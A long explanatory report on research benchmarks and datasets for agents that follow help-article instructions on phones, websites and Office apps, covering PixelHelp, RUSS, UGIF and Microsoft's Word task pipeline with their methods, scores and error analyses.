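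Some of those mistakes may have been valid answers. The home screen in the sample prompt has two Clock icons, numbered 7 and 29, and the recorded answer is 29. Settings, Photos, Maps and Contacts also appear twice. Either icon would presumably open the app, but only the one the annotator tapped counts as correct. An example from the same home screen could show PaLM which set of icons the annotators preferred, which might partly explain why same-app examples helped.

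PaLM's results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models accept far more input and can work from screenshots, so they are not limited to two examples and do not need the conversion to HTML.

### What later projects used

Researchers used PixelHelp to compare systems directly for only a short time. Venkatesh and colleagues also tested their system on it in 2022, and it solved one more task than Seq2Act. Other researchers used the instructions without the recordings. For example, Zhong and colleagues executed all 187 instructions on live emulators to produce illustrated tutorials.

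The largest reuse of PixelHelp was in *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 715,142 demonstrations. It took PixelHelp instructions that still seemed achievable, added others from people and a language model, and had annotators carry them out afresh. The part with Google's apps, which overlaps with PixelHelp, has 306 different instructions and 625,542 demonstrations, or about 2,000 per instruction, compared with one in PixelHelp.

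Rawles and colleagues also changed what the instructions tested by giving annotators short goals and starting them from a random screen, so they had to find their own way to the right place. If annotators were told to turn Wi-Fi off and found it already off, they marked the task as successful without touching the switch, a judgement that Seq2Act's grounding formula doesn't allow for.

In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 35 PixelHelp goals to agents on a live emulator. They made sure the tasks were still feasible, and had people judge the outcomes because an agent could reach the same goal by several routes. The agents completed 15 to 24 of the 35 goals, depending on the prompting method.

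Since then, papers have mostly used PixelHelp as a point of reference. Two surveys, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) and *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025), present it as an early effort that opened up the field. *LearnAct* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of phone demonstrations, has a dataset comparison table listing 187 instructions for PixelHelp and 15,283 for AndroidControl.

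RicoSCA has stayed in use longer than PixelHelp, the benchmark it was built to support. *UIPro* (2025) lists it among the notable datasets for mobile interfaces. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) includes it in the training data for a system that proposes several places to click on a screenshot and then ranks them. Before training, a larger model removes from the combined data any instructions that don't clearly match the marked element. The paper describes PixelHelp and AndroidHowTo alongside RicoSCA, but uses neither for training or testing.

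## RUSS: web help centres and steps that need the user's data

Li and colleagues kept PixelHelp simple by dropping instructions that leave a choice to the user. The same rule would exclude much of a website's help centre, where people go to reset a password or redeem a gift card. In 2021 Xu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, kept such tasks by letting their agent, RUSS (Rapid Universal Support Service), talk to the user. RUSS operates the website while the user answers questions by voice, which would suit people who can't see the screen or are driving.

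### What the help text needed

The team started from a list of the 100 most visited websites and looked for help pages with line-by-line instructions. They collected 80 tasks from 22 help centres, on subjects such as music, email and online shopping. One author then carried out every task in a browser, saved the DOM of each page, and labelled each instruction with the correct action. The same author added steps that the help text had left out and split lines that called for several actions. The dataset has 741 lines, or about 9.3 per task.

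Even the help centres of very popular websites publish instructions that a program can't execute as written. Lau and colleagues met the same problem in 2009 with their volunteers' instructions, which often packed several commands into one step. They assumed that the text had already been split and left the splitting to future work, while Xu and colleagues split the help-centre instructions by hand.

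The RUSS paper doesn't report how many lines were inserted or split during editing. In 199 of the 741 lines, the correct action is to ask the user for something. A help article addresses the user directly, so it would normally say "enter your order number" without first telling anyone to ask for it. The editor therefore probably added many of these 199 lines. The dataset stores the original wording beside the edited version, so other researchers could check this.

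The editor did not help design RUSS's action language and wrote the new lines as if teaching another person, so the wording is less likely to have been tailored to the parser.

### Six actions, including a question

After surveying online customer service tasks, the team settled on six actions:

| Action | What the agent does | Lines in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| goto | Opens a web address | 81 |
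| click | Clicks an element | 263 |
| enter | Types a stored value into an element | 186 |
| read | Reads an element's text to the user | 6 |
| say | Gives the user a message | 6 |
| ask | Asks the user for a piece of information | 199 |

The click, enter and read actions each need an element to act on. A separate function, retrieve, finds the element from a description and passes its ID to the action. RUSS has no action for choosing from a drop-down menu, so it can't correctly parse an instruction to select the user's birth month.

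The ask action collects values that the enter action later types. If a task needs an order number, RUSS asks the user for it, checks that the answer is a valid string, and stores it under a name such as "order_number". When a later line says to enter the order number, RUSS finds the stored name that matches best and types its value.

The correct answer in the dataset contains only the name of the item the user must supply, not its value. The benchmark therefore doesn't need anyone's real password or order number, and the same task works for every user. Venkatesh and colleagues later gave UGIF a prompt action for a similar purpose.

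RUSS's task is easier than a human support agent's because the edited instructions specify when to ask the user for information and what to ask for. Conversations in later datasets are less predictable. *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) describes RUSS as the first dialogue-centred dataset for web navigation. Its own dataset contains 2,337 demonstrations in which one person gives instructions by chat, often changing topic, and another operates the browser.

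Agents are still bad at deciding when to ask the user for information. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on phone tasks with missing details, the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the information that only the user could supply. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Yet in *MemU-Bench* (2026), letting an agent ask for clues about missing details raised its success rate from 13.6% to 39.0%.

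### One instruction, from sentence to element

RUSS translates each instruction into ThingTalk, a small programming language. The full language has wider uses, including transactions and virtual assistants, according to *ThingTalk* (2022). Xu and colleagues use a subset for web pages, which the conference abstract calls WebLang. One of their examples is this line:

"Enter the user's order number in the text field that says order number"

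The parser turns it into a search for an element, followed by an action on whatever the search returns:

```
@retrieve(description = "order number", type = input)
  ⇒ @enter(text = order_number, element = id)
```

The phrase "order number" occurs twice in the sentence, and the parser has to treat one occurrence as the description that identifies the box and the other as the name of the stored value, `order_number`. Besides a description and a type, `retrieve` accepts a position on the page or relative to another element, such as "below".

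The parser is a neural network that reads the sentence and writes the ThingTalk code token by token, copying unfamiliar words from the sentence. The team trained it on 1.5 million artificial instructions generated from about 840 templates, and used no real help text. Li and colleagues also trained on artificial data with RicoSCA.

Simple rules first replace web addresses, element types and page locations with placeholders, so that the network doesn't have to reproduce a long address. On the 30 tasks set aside for development, parsing accuracy was 88.2% with this step and 77.6% without it.

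Next, the grounding model searches the page's DOM. In the example, element 48 is a label with the text "order number" and element 49 is the text box beside it. The model works in three stages:

1. It keeps only elements of the right type and in the right part of the page. This removes the label, although its text matches the description perfectly.
2. If the instruction mentions a neighbouring element, it keeps only candidates in the right position relative to that element.
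3. It converts the description and each remaining candidate's text into vectors, using a language model called Sentence-BERT, and picks the candidate whose vector is most similar.

The result is `@enter(text = order_number, element = 49)`. In the published example, the box has no text of its own. The model would easily pick the box if it were the only one on the page, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how it would choose among several unlabelled boxes.

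### 76.7% of single instructions

The test set has 437 lines from 50 tasks. A parse counts as correct only if every token matches the annotation.

| What the team measured | Test lines | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, all lines | 437 | 87.0% |
| Parsing, lines that need an element | 252 | 81.4% |
| Parsing, other lines | 185 | 94.6% |
| Finding the right element, starting from the text | 252 | 63.6% |
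| Whole action | 437 | 76.7% |

The last figure is an average of two very different ones. If RUSS gets 63.6% of the 252 element lines right and 94.6% of the other 185, its overall accuracy is 76.7%. The other lines are much easier because most of them have the agent ask a question or open an address, and they raise the overall accuracy considerably. RUSS fails on more than a third of the lines that require it to operate the page.

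The team also tested two alternatives on those 252 lines. One skips ThingTalk, compares the whole sentence with each element's text, and finds the right element 51.1% of the time. The other, a 2018 neural model called PhraseNode, finds it 46.5% of the time. Parsing into ThingTalk first helps because it separates facts about the element, such as its type, from the rest of the sentence, and each fact narrows the search.

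RUSS scores lowest, at 36.7%, on lines that give a location on the page. Many of these lines refer to a picture, such as the "hamburger" menu icon, and RUSS can't process images. Some developers also leave an element's visible label out of its text in the DOM, where RUSS searches for it.

The paper's introduction gives 85% for parsing and 75% for grounding, but its tables give 87.0% and 63.6%. The two grounding figures may be defined differently. Xu and colleagues estimate that the grounding model would reach 73.0% if every parse were correct, which is close to 75%, while the 63.6% includes parsing errors. The lower figure is the right one for what the system achieves from the text of an instruction.

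The team also gave 12 people invented account details and had them try five tasks, such as redeeming an Amazon gift card and logging out of all Spotify accounts, both with RUSS and in a browser. Participants completed 98% of the tasks with RUSS and 85% in the browser. Times were similar, except that RUSS was significantly faster for the unfamiliar task of finding a Pinterest ad account number.

According to the paper, 69% of users preferred RUSS to navigating help pages, but with 12 users that percentage isn't possible (eight would be 67% and nine would be 75%). The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions about preferences in general.

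### From single steps to whole tasks

Xu and colleagues don't report how many whole tasks RUSS gets right. An estimate can start from the same assumption as the earlier ones for Windows and PixelHelp, that steps succeed independently. For n steps that each succeed with probability p:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

With p = 0.767 and n = 9.3, the formula predicts that about 8.5% of tasks would be entirely correct. To complete half of such tasks, RUSS would need about 93% accuracy per instruction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how small gains in step accuracy greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. The paper states that the formula assumes accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake.

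RUSS is 63.6% accurate on lines that need an element and 94.6% accurate on lines that don't. An average task has about 5.7 lines of the first kind and 3.6 of the second, so using the separate accuracies lowers the estimated chance of getting every line right to about 6%.

Differences in task length, by contrast, raise the average success rate. If each line has a 76.7% chance of success, a four-line task has a 35% chance and a 14-line task has a 2% chance. Their average is about 18%, twice the 9% that the formula gives for a task of their average length, nine lines.

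The assumption of independence matters more. RUSS got about 102 of the 437 test lines wrong. If these errors were spread evenly, all 50 tasks would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, and all tasks had the same length, about 38 tasks would be free of errors. A line accuracy of 76.7% could therefore mean that RUSS completed anywhere from none of the tasks to about three quarters of them.

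Some concentration is likely, because lines in the same task usually share a website and a writer. A site with unlabelled icons can defeat RUSS again and again, while a site with clear labels causes no trouble. Two projects that published both kinds of score show how far off the formula can be. One is the 2010 Windows system of Branavan and colleagues, on its original 40 test articles. The other comes from Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, who tested models on saved pages from popular websites:

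| Project | Steps correct | Average steps | Tasks correct if independent | Tasks actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branavan and colleagues | 79.3% | 10 | about 10% | 51.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 52.0% | 7.3 | about 0.8% | 5.2% |

The Windows system's step accuracy was close to RUSS's, but it completed five times as many articles as the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison, for agents that call web services without a graphical interface. On chains of 20 subtasks, the agents' success rate was 74.4%, compared with the 41.4% expected if errors were independent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which doesn't check every intermediate result.

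Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their earlier output contained some, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with repeated runs in which one departure from the usual sequence of calls raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. This also makes the formula too pessimistic about whole tasks, because the first mistake already fails the task and later ones only lower the step accuracy that the estimate uses.

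In RUSS's test, an error on one step can't cause an error on the next. The parser handles each instruction separately, and, as in PixelHelp, the next step starts from the correct saved page even after a mistake.

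## UGIF: demonstrations recorded in eight languages and articles that no longer match

Xu and colleagues repaired their help articles before testing RUSS on them. A year later, Venkatesh and colleagues at Google Research left Google's phone help articles unchanged, including those that no longer matched the phone. They named their dataset UGIF, for UI Grounded Instruction Following, and called it the successor to PixelHelp.

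UGIF is intended for new smartphone users, especially in developing countries. Such a user might ask a question aloud in Kannada or Swahili, while Google's answer is only in English and the phone's menus are in a third language. The system should find the right article, work out the steps and show the user where to tap. UGIF therefore has questions and screens in eight languages (English, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Gujarati, Bengali, Swahili and Spanish), but instructions only in English. The conference version of the paper, *UGIF-DATASET* (Venkatesh, Talukdar and Narayanan, 2024), reports 523 articles, which makes 4,184 tasks across the eight languages.

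### From help page to macros

The team crawled Google's support site and extracted the steps with simple rules that match an ordered list under a header. This method needs no trained model, but it misses procedures written as paragraphs, so UGIF probably contains the more neatly formatted part of Google's help.

Annotators did the rest by hand. They translated each question, spoke it aloud for a recording, and wrote the steps as macros, which are short commands that a program can execute:

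| Macro | What it does |
|---|---|
| tap(e) | Taps the element e |
| toggle(e, val) | Finds the element e, then taps the nearest switch |
| home() | Presses Android's home button |
| back() | Presses the back button |
| prompt(a) | Asks the user to do a, and waits until they have acted |

The prompt macro is similar to the ask action in RUSS, but RUSS collects a value and types it into the page itself, while UGIF hands the whole step to the user. This allowed the team to keep steps such as "Select the email you want to move to trash".

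In the toggle macro, val is the desired position of the switch, True for on and False for off. But the macro, as defined, taps the nearest switch without first checking its position, so it can turn a setting the wrong way, just as a replayed tap can.

The paper's example is an article on blocking calls from unknown numbers. The record below uses the field names from the paper's outline. The outline abbreviates the macros after the first, so the later ones here are inferred from the article's text. The coordinates are illustrative.

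```
query               "How to block calls from unknown numbers?"
query_i18n          the question as text in the other languages
query_i18n_speech   recordings of annotators speaking it
instruction_txt     the article's four steps, in short:
                     1. open Phone; 2. choose More;
                     3. go to Settings, then Blocked numbers;
                     4. switch Unknown on
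instruction_mark    the same text, with element names in quotes
macros              tap("Phone"); tap("More"); tap("Settings");
                    tap("Blocked numbers"); toggle("Unknown", True)
url                 the address of the help page
url_content         the page's HTML
ui_screens          one entry for each recorded step:
    ui_xml          the view hierarchy
    ui_screenshot   an image file
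    ui_elements     one entry for each element on the screen:
        ui_str      "Phone"
        ui_str_i18n "फ़ोन" (Hindi), "ದೂರವಾಣಿ" (Kannada), ...
        ui_bbox     [0, 0, 10, 20]
        ui_type     0 (a code for button, switch and so on)
    ui_action       0 (the first element in ui_elements)
```

The article has four steps and the record has five macros, because the third step contains two taps. Annotators split that step when they wrote the macros but left the article's text unchanged, so the parser still has to learn the split. Because Google keeps editing its help pages, the saved copy of the page lets anyone who doubts a record see what the annotator was reading.

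The articles cover 12 apps, including Settings, Gmail, Chrome and Google Earth, and recordings average 6.3 screens. The team set aside 152 articles for training, 106 for development and 265 for testing.

### The recording loop

The annotators worked in India, Kenya and Mexico. They had to pass a multiple-choice test of how well they understood the written and spoken language, but got no training in Android. None of them did more than 50 tasks. They carried out each article on a virtual Android device, and the recording went around in a loop:

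1. The annotator looks at the screen and chooses an action.
2. The recorder saves a screenshot, the view hierarchy as an XML file (a text format for nested data) and the chosen action.
3. The recorder forwards the action to the virtual device, where UIAutomator, Android's framework for testing interfaces, executes it.
4. The screen changes, and the annotator chooses again.

The second step has to come before the third because the recorded action is a position in the current screen's list of elements. If the recorder saved the screen after the tap on "More", it would pair that tap with the menu the tap opened, and the recorded number would point to an unrelated menu item. The error would be harder to spot with a switch. The label "Unknown" would still be there, but the switch beside it would already be on, so a model trained on the record would learn to tap switches that are already in the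 right position.

Timing is another reason, because a recorder that saved the screen just after an action could catch it half drawn. According to Android Developers, screen transitions take an unpredictable amount of time, so test programs have to wait explicitly for a new window. By the time an annotator has read a screen and made a choice, the screen has usually finished drawing.

Venkatesh and colleagues limited the annotators to eight actions:

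- tap a UI element;
- press the home button;
- press the back button;
- prompt the user for input;
- toggle a switch or checkbox;
- scroll up or down;
- mark the task as complete;
- declare an error in the article and end the recording early.

The first five correspond to the macros. Scrolling has no macro because help articles rarely mention it. Whether "Blocked numbers" is visible depends on screen size and menu length, which the writer at Google doesn't know. An agent therefore has to add the scrolling itself, which PixelHelp never required. There is no action for typing, so any step that needs text presumably becomes a prompt.

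Marking completion and declaring an error don't change anything on the phone, but without them, a recording that stops could mean either that the annotator had finished or that they had given up because the article was wrong.

### Seven more languages from the apps' own files

The team recorded the tasks only in English and produced the other seven versions by replacing the text, since recording every task in each language would have multiplied the work by eight.

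This is possible because of how Android apps store text. Android Developers' *Localize your app* tells developers to keep text out of the program code, in a default file and a separate file for each additional language. Android then loads the strings that match the phone's language. All these files are inside the APK, the package used to install the app. For each English string on a recorded screen, Venkatesh and colleagues searched the APK's resource files and substituted the developers' own translation, or left the English if they found none.

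The resulting screens usually mix two languages, and so do those on real phones. In the Android guide's example, an app's Japanese file contains every string except the title, so a phone set to Japanese shows the title in English and everything else in Japanese.

The method also uses the same screens and correct actions in all eight languages, so a harder screen can't explain a difference in scores between Hindi and English. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a later multilingual benchmark, criticises existing tests for lacking this strict alignment and provides it in six languages.

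Still, a search for English text can't find everything that Android would translate, because apps assemble some strings as they run. For example, the Android guide has a template that displays "5 days until holiday", in which the app fills in "5 days". No file contains the finished sentence, so a plain search would miss it and leave it in English, though a real phone would translate it. Venkatesh and colleagues don't say whether they handled such templates. If they didn't, UGIF's screens contain too much English, which would make the tasks easier because the articles are also in English.

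Replacing the text also leaves the layout unchanged, and the element outlines in UGIF come from the English screens. IBM's figures, reproduced by the publisher tcworld, allow 100 to 200% more space for labels of up to ten characters translated from English into other European languages. On a real phone set to Spanish, longer labels can wrap and push a menu item off the bottom of the screen, so the user has to scroll where the English-speaking annotator did not. *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps* (2026) looks for truncated text, broken layouts and untranslated labels after a change of language, but only the untranslated labels can turn up in UGIF. Android apps can also sort lists differently or show other graphics depending on the language, and replacing the text changes neither.

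The biggest limitation for current agents is that the record has only one screenshot per step, taken from the English device. Translations are stored only as text beside each element, so an agent can be tested in Kannada if it reads the element list, but one that works from pixels would apparently always see English.

### A baseline in three parts

To find out how hard the tasks were, Venkatesh and colleagues built a system with separate components for finding the article, parsing it and grounding each macro on the screen.

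To retrieve an article, the system first uses Google's speech recognition to turn the spoken question into text. A model called LaBSE then converts the text into a vector. LaBSE is trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language, so a question in Hindi should land near its English equivalent. The system picks the article whose title vector is closest to the question's.

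With written questions, it found the right article 93.0% of the time in Swahili and at least 94.6% of the time in every other language. With spoken questions, accuracy fell to 76.4% in Swahili and to between 88.6% and 94.8% in the other languages. Background noise, unclear voices and technical words such as "cache" caused many of the speech recognition errors. Accuracy would probably be lower with real users, because the annotators were translating and reading out the article's own title, and someone who has never seen the title might describe the problem quite differently.

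In the parsing step, a language model translates the English steps into macros. The output counts as correct only if it exactly matches the annotator's whole sequence. The team tried putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning (further training of the model itself), and soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a sequence of 50 vectors placed before the input. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

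| Model | Method | Articles parsed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 | 20 examples in the prompt | 46% |
| GPT-3, 175 | 20 examples in the prompt | 50.9% |
| PaLM, 8 | Soft prompt tuning | 49.1% |
| PaLM, 540 | Soft prompt tuning | 66.8% |
| PaLM, 8 | Fine-tuning | 64.5% |
| T5, 11 | Fine-tuning | 66.8% |
| PaLM, 540 | Fine-tuning | 70.1% |

Fine-tuning on about 150 articles helped far more than model size did. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 540-billion-parameter model by more than 18 points. Adding more examples to the prompt wasn't possible because 30 exceeded the model's input limit.

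With 20 examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM model made several kinds of mistakes. Given an article on purchase authentication in Google Play, it left out the tap on the profile icon. For "select one or more emails" it wrote a `select` macro, which doesn't exist. In Google Earth it tapped "Gridlines" and then toggled it, when toggling it was enough. The fine-tuned model also skipped and invented macros, but some of its errors were trivial, such as including a full stop in an element's name.

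**Grounding.** The system compares the name in the macro with every element on the screen. If v(x) is LaBSE's vector for the name and v(e) its vector for an element's text, the system finds the element e* with the highest cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. It then applies a threshold T:

- if cos(v(x), v(e*)) ≥ T, tap e*, or the switch nearest to it;
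- otherwise, scroll down and compare again.

The team tuned the threshold T on the development set. A low threshold makes the system accept poor matches, while a high one makes it scroll past elements that the writer described in slightly different words.

UGIF used large language models only to parse help articles, because the articles are public but a user's screen is private. LaBSE was meant to run on the phone itself.

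For English they also tried a much simpler measure, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two labels share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Battery share" and "Battery percentage" have one word in common out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. "Compose" and "Start chat" score 0.

### 48.6% in English, 32.1% in Swahili

The team scored whole tasks by exact match, and the system completed 129 of the 265 test articles in English. In the results below, the first row uses human-written macros, so it measures only grounding, and the second uses macros from the fine-tuned PaLM.

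| Parser | English | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali | Marathi | Kannada | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 52.8% | 49.8% | 43.7% | 41.5% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 35.4% |
| PaLM | 48.6% | 46.4% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 37.7% | 36.6% | 33.6% | 32.1% |

The 32% that the abstract gives for languages other than English is the result for Swahili, the lowest of the seven. The average across all seven is about 38%. These results don't seem to include retrieval errors. If retrieval finds the right article for 76.4% of spoken Swahili questions, and retrieval errors are independent of the other errors, the chance of getting from a spoken question to a finished task is about 25%.

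The parser reads the same English article regardless of the phone's language, so the whole difference between the languages comes from matching English names to translated labels.

Parsing errors had surprisingly little effect. PaLM got 79 of the 265 articles wrong by the exact-match standard, yet replacing human macros with PaLM's only reduced the number of tasks completed in English from 140 to 129. Some of the wrong parses must have been harmless, since a stray full stop hardly changes a LaBSE vector. Others were probably in articles where grounding would have failed anyway.

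With human macros, plain word overlap solved 55.4% of the English tasks, more than either neural model. LaBSE solved 52.8%, or seven fewer tasks, and UiBERT, a model trained specifically on phone interfaces, solved 31.7%. Word overlap had come last on PixelHelp. It likely did better here partly because people had already extracted the element names, which Google's writers mostly copy from the screen. It can't work across languages, though, because "Phone" and "फ़ोन" have no word in common.

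In 84.5% of LaBSE's failures in English, the system found no element similar enough and kept scrolling. In one case, the article used "Compose" for a button labeled "Start chat", so the system scrolled past it and eventually reported an error. In another 5.2% of failures, the system tapped a partial match it should have rejected. In a further 5.2%, it lacked information about how Google names its apps, such as whether "Google Play" meant Play Store or Google One.

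These scores come from PaLM, GPT-3 and T5, which are several generations old. A current agent can read the article and the screen together, without a similarity threshold, but the language gap remains. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests agents on websites in several languages, and GPT-6 Luna's accuracy there is 83.6% in English, 8.9 points lower in Hindi and 11.2 points lower in Bengali. UGIF's baseline lost 8.6 and 10.9 points in the same two languages. The new losses are proportionally smaller because the English score is much higher, but they don't shrink reliably from one model to the next. The older GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 7.3 points in Bengali.

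### Articles that no longer match the phone

Annotators using Android 12 marked 29% of UGIF's articles as not matching the interface, even though the vendor had written these articles about its own apps.

Articles that no longer matched the app stayed in the dataset. If the route was still recognisable, annotators could adapt the instructions, for instance by tapping "Start chat" instead of the article's "Compose". If they couldn't complete the task, they declared an error and ended the recording.

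It isn't clear how many annotators did which. The paper's text describes the 29% as articles that didn't match, while its table of statistics lists 29.9% of tutorials as "failing due to UI drift". If the figure covers only recordings that ended in an error, the share of articles with some mismatch is higher.

Exact match is also an awkward fit for the adapted recordings, because the team chose it to make the agent follow the article, and in these recordings the annotator did not follow it.

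UGIF reports that the effect of outdated articles on the success rate couldn't be measured, because each app was captured at only one moment. The paper's figures still allow a rough upper limit. If the test set has the same share of outdated articles, about 79 of its 265 are outdated and 186 are sound. If the system failed on every outdated article, its 129 successes would be 69% of the sound ones, close to the 71.1% it achieved on PixelHelp. Outdated articles could therefore explain nearly the whole gap between the two benchmarks, though the true effect is probably smaller, since the system will have got some of them right.

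Some mismatches are harder for an agent to handle than others. *MAGNET* (2026) distinguishes appearance drift, where developers redesign an element but keep its function, from workflow drift, where they reorganise the steps. A renamed button is close to appearance drift, and an agent with some knowledge of language can work out which button the article means. If a setting has moved to another menu, the agent has to search for it and can use the article only as a guide to what the user wants. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) recommends treating stored knowledge of interfaces in general as a hint that may be out of date and checking it against the screen.

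UGIF's baseline couldn't do that, and its worst mistakes came from choosing elements that almost matched. In one case, the article's instructions were to tap "Send feedback", but that button no longer existed and the system chose "Send a message". In another, it should have scrolled down to "Battery share" but picked "Battery percentage", which was already visible.

Stopping would have been better in the first case, because the user would have known that something was wrong and the phone would have been left as it was. After a wrong tap, the system carries out the remaining steps on the wrong screen, and a beginner relying on it to learn the phone cannot tell. Venkatesh and colleagues consider these errors the most serious, even though they account for only about seven failures in the English test.

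Exact match doesn't reflect this judgement. To see what it leaves out, let a correct tap be worth 1 to the user, stopping 0 and a wrong tap −c. If the system is right with probability p, tapping is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is better than stopping only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong tap does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should tap only when it is at least 80% sure. Exact match in effect adds no penalty for a wrong tap (c = 0), because a wrong tap and an unnecessary stop both fail the task. Guessing is therefore always worthwhile, except on articles where the annotator declared an error and the right answer is to stop.

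*VenusBench-GD* (2025) found that later models also tend to comply with instructions that the screen contradicts. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) treats termination as the correct response when the current screen doesn't support an instruction, for example when the user asks for the red button and all the visible buttons are blue. That rule would be too strict for help articles, because an item missing from the screen may be reachable by scrolling, as "Battery share" was. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) measures how often a system stops when it shouldn't, by giving it 54 impossible instructions and 510 possible ones and counting how many of the possible ones it refuses.

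Researchers who reused UGIF have sometimes removed the outdated articles. *AutoTask* (2023), a system built on GPT-4, used only the tasks in Android's Settings app and kept 100 after discarding outdated ones. The researchers turned questions into commands and filled in missing details, so that "how to delete a Google account" became "delete the Google account named Alice". AutoTask worked from these commands without the article, could go back after a mistake, and completed 93% of the tasks, compared with 67% for a simpler GPT-4 agent. These figures can't be compared with UGIF's exact-match scores because people judged the results by hand. The cleaned set also no longer tests how an agent handles a wrong article.

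The same study used PixelHelp, which had been released three years earlier. The researchers removed the instructions that system and app updates had made obsolete, leaving 67 of the original 187.

AutoTask had trouble with near-matches even on up-to-date tasks. Given the command "lock screen when app unpinning", it focused on the word "lock" and repeatedly tried to add a PIN to the phone.

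## Microsoft's automated pipeline from Office documentation to recorded runs

Human annotators recorded every task in UGIF. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wanted thousands of recordings to train an agent for Word and considered manual recording too slow and expensive. In the pipeline they published in December 2024, a language model turns a help article into function calls, a program executes them in Word, and a language model evaluates the result. In November 2025, Mu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, extended the idea to Excel and PowerPoint with GUI-360°, which is both a training set and a benchmark.

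### Extracting tasks and plans

Wang and colleagues gathered Microsoft 365 documentation, WikiHow pages about Windows applications, and a 1% sample of a year's Bing queries that mentioned applications such as Word. They filtered out non-English text, unusually short or long entries, and anything that didn't describe a task on a computer, such as smartphone instructions. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the material into pairs, each with a task ("How to change the font size in Word?") and a step-by-step plan.

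A documentation page supplies both the request and the plan, but a search query is only a few words long. GPT-4o expanded each query into a full request and presumably wrote the plan too, so no product team had checked its steps. Wang and colleagues don't report how many request-plan pairs came from each source.

This produced 29,182 pairs. GPT-4o then made harder variants by adding requirements, using at most 20 extra words. For example, "Create a drop-down list in Excel" became a task with two lists, where the choice in the first determines the options in the second. The 47,490 variants brought the total to 76,672 pairs, so GPT-4o generated about 62% of the tasks and their plans.

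### Filling in the missing document and text

These plans are still written for people, and a program cannot carry out a task such as "highlight text in document" without a particular document and text. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues prepared template Word files containing paragraphs, tables, figures and other items. Each file has a short description, such as "A doc with a chart".

Microsoft's *Instantiation*, a page of documentation for the pipeline's code, explains how the program chooses a file. It converts the task and the descriptions into vectors and takes the file with the closest description, or a random file if the matching fails. GPT-4 then receives the task, the article's steps, the contents of the file, the controls on the screen and a list of permitted functions. It writes a specific request and the function calls to fulfil it. If the file contained the word "Hello", the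 result might look like this:

```
task      Highlight text in document
request   Highlight the word "Hello" in the document
step 1    select_text(text="Hello")
step 2    click_input(control="Highlight", button="left", double=False)
```

A further model call checks whether the request is suitable, for example whether it is specific enough.

The rewriting can change the article's instructions. The *Result* page of the same Microsoft documentation contains a full record for a task on bulleted lists. In the original text, the user places the cursor at the beginning of the line, then clicks the Bullets button and chooses a bullet style. In the rewritten version, the program selects the words "text to edit" with a function call and clicks "Bullets", without choosing a style. The program also selects the text by name, whereas a person would have to find it on the page. An agent trained on this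 record would learn to click a button but would get no practice in locating text with the mouse.

### Running the calls and judging the result

The program executes the calls without consulting a model. For each click, it searches the controls in the Word window for the name in the plan, so it matches "Highlight" to the button "Text Highlight Color". It takes a screenshot after every step. In the record for the bulleted-list task, GPT-4's rewriting took 15.6 seconds, the execution 5.8 seconds and the final judgement 8.7 seconds.

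If a call fails, for instance because the named control isn't there, the pipeline discards the task. The model may have written a bad plan, or the article may be out of date, but the dataset records neither problem. UGIF's annotators, by contrast, could declare an error in an article. The pipeline also loses tasks in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, because GPT-4 has to write the whole sequence in advance, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

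A run without errors can still be wrong, for example if it highlights the wrong word. The pipeline therefore uses GPT-4o to judge each remaining run from the request, the actions, the screenshots and the changes to the Word file. Word stores text and formatting as XML, so a successful run adds a highlight colour to the entry for "Hello". GPT-4o outputs "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the pipeline keeps only the runs marked "yes".

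### 2,192 approved runs in Word

Wang and colleagues ended up with 2,192 approved runs, 1,757 for training and 435 for testing. They don't report how many tasks entered the pipeline or how many each check removed. They later sampled 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed, so if these came from the same pool, at most 49% of the tasks succeeded. The approved runs are also short, with 3,959 steps across the training runs, or about 2.3 each.

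The team trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on this data in four stages. It learned first from the plans and then from the approved runs. In the third stage, it attempted the 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed, now choosing one action at a time in the live application. It solved 496 of them, and the team added these runs to the training data. The last stage was reinforcement learning on the 1,788 tasks still unsolved.

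On stored screens, the model completed 35.6% of the 435 test tasks after the first stage, 76.8% after the second, 79.3% after the third and 81.2% after the fourth. The team then ran the final model live in Windows 11, with GPT-4o judging whether each task succeeded.

| Model | Tasks correct, stored screens | Tasks correct, live | Seconds per live task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B, text only | 81.2% | 71.0% | 30 |
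| GPT-4o, text only | 67.2% | 63.0% | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini, text only | 62.3% | 57.8% | 35 |
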